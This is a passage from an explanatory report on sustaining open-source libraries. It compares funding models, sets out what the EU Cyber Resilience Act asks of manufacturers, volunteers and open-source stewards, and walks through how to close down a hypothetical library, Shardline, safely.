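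These findings don't measure security, because Yue and Nagle didn't record how quickly anyone fixed flaws, who reviewed the fixes or who could publish a release. They report that as late as July 2024, almost two years after the transfer, only Meta's employees could complete a merge. This is based on the project's documentation, which may have been out of date. If it was correct, one company still controlled merges, even though the board had by then grown well beyond its six founding members. Having a board also doesn't stop someone from stealing a publishing credential.

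Donating a library to a foundation is still worth considering when rival companies need the library and don't trust its host. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which uses PyTorch as a case, reports that individual developers inside a company often champion such a donation, so the decision doesn't have to start with executives.

### Choosing where to put money

A foundation, a salary, a public fund and a security grant relieve different kinds of dependence.

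| Support | What it mainly helps with | Evidence so far | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | A neutral owner for the name and business decisions | Chip makers did more work on PyTorch, but total participation barely rose | The developers leave anyway, as with MXNet |
| Paid maintainer | Time, and knowledge of the code | curl's paying customers kept full service during its break from reports | The payer changes its mind |
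| Public fund | Maintenance that no single company wants to pay for | In a simulation of Rust, adding developers to the most downloaded libraries cut risk sharply | The grant ends before anyone else learns the code |
| Company security grant | A specific job, such as an audit or a safer pipeline | A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft produced 99 checked reports for six projects | Nobody has time to act on the results |

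The evidence for foundations is the most careful, but it covers one very large project and measures only participation. The simulation assumes each added developer is as useful as it predicts. The curl example shows only that a contract can secure attention for those who pay. For a small library with an overworked maintainer, paying for regular time is the most direct remedy, though nobody in these examples measured how much faster a paid maintainer fixes flaws.

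The size and duration of support matter as much as its type. When GitHub launched its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024, it offered 125 projects $10,000 each. If a developer costs $150,000 a year, $10,000 pays for about three and a half weeks. That could be enough time to replace old tokens, set up approvals and write a succession plan, but a second person can't learn a difficult scheduler that quickly. Funding that person for one day a week over a year would cost $30,000 and give them a realistic chance of learning it.

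Some governments pay for longer-term work. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has financed maintenance of open-source infrastructure since 2022. The European Commission's open-source strategy includes an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" and a plan to map critical dependencies, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A map would help funders direct money to little-known libraries that many products share, but they would also need to check whether each library has a maintainer with time to use the money.

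A sponsor can easily create a new dependence while relieving an old one. If Norrell pays Asha's whole salary, a second company would help more by paying for Carla's time than by taking over Asha's contract. Both sponsors should promise several months' notice before ending their funding. Neither should ask for a publishing account in return, since that would add another account a thief could steal.

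### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of companies

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives companies another reason to look after the libraries they use. It sets security duties for manufacturers that place products containing software on the EU market. The act entered into force in December 2024 but applies in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
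| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties |

The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties took effect on 11 September. They also cover products already on the market. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send details. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The 24- and 72-hour limits also apply to severe incidents, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notice. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

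Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product or its users' systems. A company that shipped a product containing October's malicious version of LiteLLM would probably have had to report the incident. Because the reporting limit is 24 hours, the company needs to know which libraries its products contain before an incident occurs.

From December 2027, a manufacturer will also have to check the components it builds into its products, including free ones. For example, it can check whether a component gets regular security updates and whether it has known flaws. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and deal with the flaw in its own product. Where applicable, it should also give the maintainer its fix.

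The manufacturer must handle flaws in the whole product for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. This duty continues even if a library's maintainer leaves, so the manufacturer could have to maintain an abandoned library for several years. It must also keep a machine-readable list of components, but the list only has to cover the product's direct dependencies. A company that lists only those could miss a one-person package two levels down, whose flaws it must also handle.

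BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Obligations* (2026) puts the maximum fine for manufacturers at €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### Who is exempt, and what stewards must do

Most volunteers don't need to do anything. Open-source software falls under the Act only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The Act therefore leaves out:

- people who contribute code to a project that isn't their responsibility;
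- people who publish open-source software without making money from it;
- non-profit organisations that spend everything they earn, after costs, on their non-profit aims;
- package registries, as long as they only host the software.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, regular releases don't make a project commercial, and neither does funding or code from a manufacturer. A sponsor can therefore pay for maintenance without turning the volunteers into manufacturers under the Act. However, a project can come under the Act if it charges more for support than the support costs, or if it takes donations that exceed its costs with the aim of making a profit. OpenSSF's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Brief Guide for Open Source Software (OSS) Developers* gives contributors and unpaid publishers the same reassurance, but warns that their position changes once they try to sell the software or support for it.

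The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use and play a main part in keeping it going. Some foundations and companies qualify, but individuals can't. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* states that not every project needs a steward and that one steward may support several.

A steward must write and follow a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of flaws, and must cooperate with the authorities when they ask. It must also report exploited flaws in software it helps develop, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that work. The European Commission notes that stewards face no administrative fines. Their duties appear to begin on 11 December 2027, because Article 24, which sets them out, isn't among the parts that apply early.

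At Shardline, Norrell would probably be a steward if it pays for the library but doesn't make money from it. If it sold an edition of the library, it would be the manufacturer of that edition. Asha's salary wouldn't determine which role Norrell has, because the Act disregards how a project financed its development. A start-up in Norrell's position should get legal advice, since supporting a library is not always easy to distinguish from making money from it.

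In July, the European Commission tried to make that line clearer with non-binding guidance that includes 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the guidance places freely available software generally outside the Act unless it is part of a commercial activity. Many people may not have heard about the guidance. A month before it came out, Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported OpenSSF's warning that 66 per cent of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act's deadline and unready for it.

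The Act could bring small projects more fixes and perhaps more money, because manufacturers will have to repair flaws that they could previously leave to volunteers. It could also bring more email, since a manufacturer that needs to check 300 libraries may send 300 questionnaires. Volunteers have no duty to answer, but one who receives dozens of questionnaires has less time to fix flaws.

One way to avoid the questionnaires is a voluntary security attestation, a shared assessment of a project that many manufacturers could rely on. The Act allows the Commission to set up such programmes and lets manufacturers pay for the assessment. The Open Source Initiative wanted attestations to become a way to fund projects. It reports that the Commission has promised to speed them up but hasn't explicitly mentioned funding.

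The Act doesn't require a library to have a second maintainer or a second publisher. If Ben is the only publisher and is away when a manufacturer sends Asha a fix, the manufacturer can protect its own customers with a patched copy, but everyone who installs Shardline from PyPI has to wait for Ben to publish the fix.

### Closing a project when nobody can take over

Some projects won't find a successor or a sponsor, and a planned closure is much safer for users than a maintainer who slowly stops answering. Closing a project takes more than clicking GitHub's archive button, as Dawn Foster (2026), in *From Active To Archive*, points out. She recommends a guide from CHAOSS, which the US government's Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services has improved and partly automated. If Asha and Norrell decided to close Shardline, they could do it in this order:

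1. **Ask for a successor publicly, with a deadline.** libxml2's maintainer gave notice and the project had two new maintainers about twelve weeks later. If only a stranger comes forward, Asha can link to their fork instead of handing over Shardline's name.
2. **Announce the dates.** The notice should carry its own date and give separate dates for the end of new features and the end of security fixes. It belongs on the registry page as well as in the repository, because many users never visit the repository. Theano's users got a year of minimal maintenance, which is a better model than the three months that MXNet's and TGI's users had.
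3. **Publish a careful last release.** It should fix every known flaw that Asha can fix and list the ones she can't. It should also loosen unnecessary limits on the versions of its dependencies, so that users can still install later security fixes for them.
4. **Help users leave.** Asha can name two or three alternatives and convert one real example to each. Norrell can write directly to the companies it knows are using the library.
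5. **Lock the publishing accounts.** The owners should disconnect the release pipeline from the registry, delete all tokens and remove everyone else's publishing rights. They should leave the old releases online, since deleting them would break other people's software, and keep paying for any domain name that their account email addresses use.
6. **Archive the repository last.** Nobody can open an issue in an archived repository, so the notice should first give an address for reports of serious flaws. Asha may not fix them, but she can still warn users and ask a vulnerability database to mark every version as affected.

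If Norrell sells a Shardline product in the EU and shuts down after December 2027, it will have to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. Norrell should plan the library's closure while it can still pay Asha. Three months of her salary, set aside early, would pay for her to make the last release and answer most of the questions that follow it.
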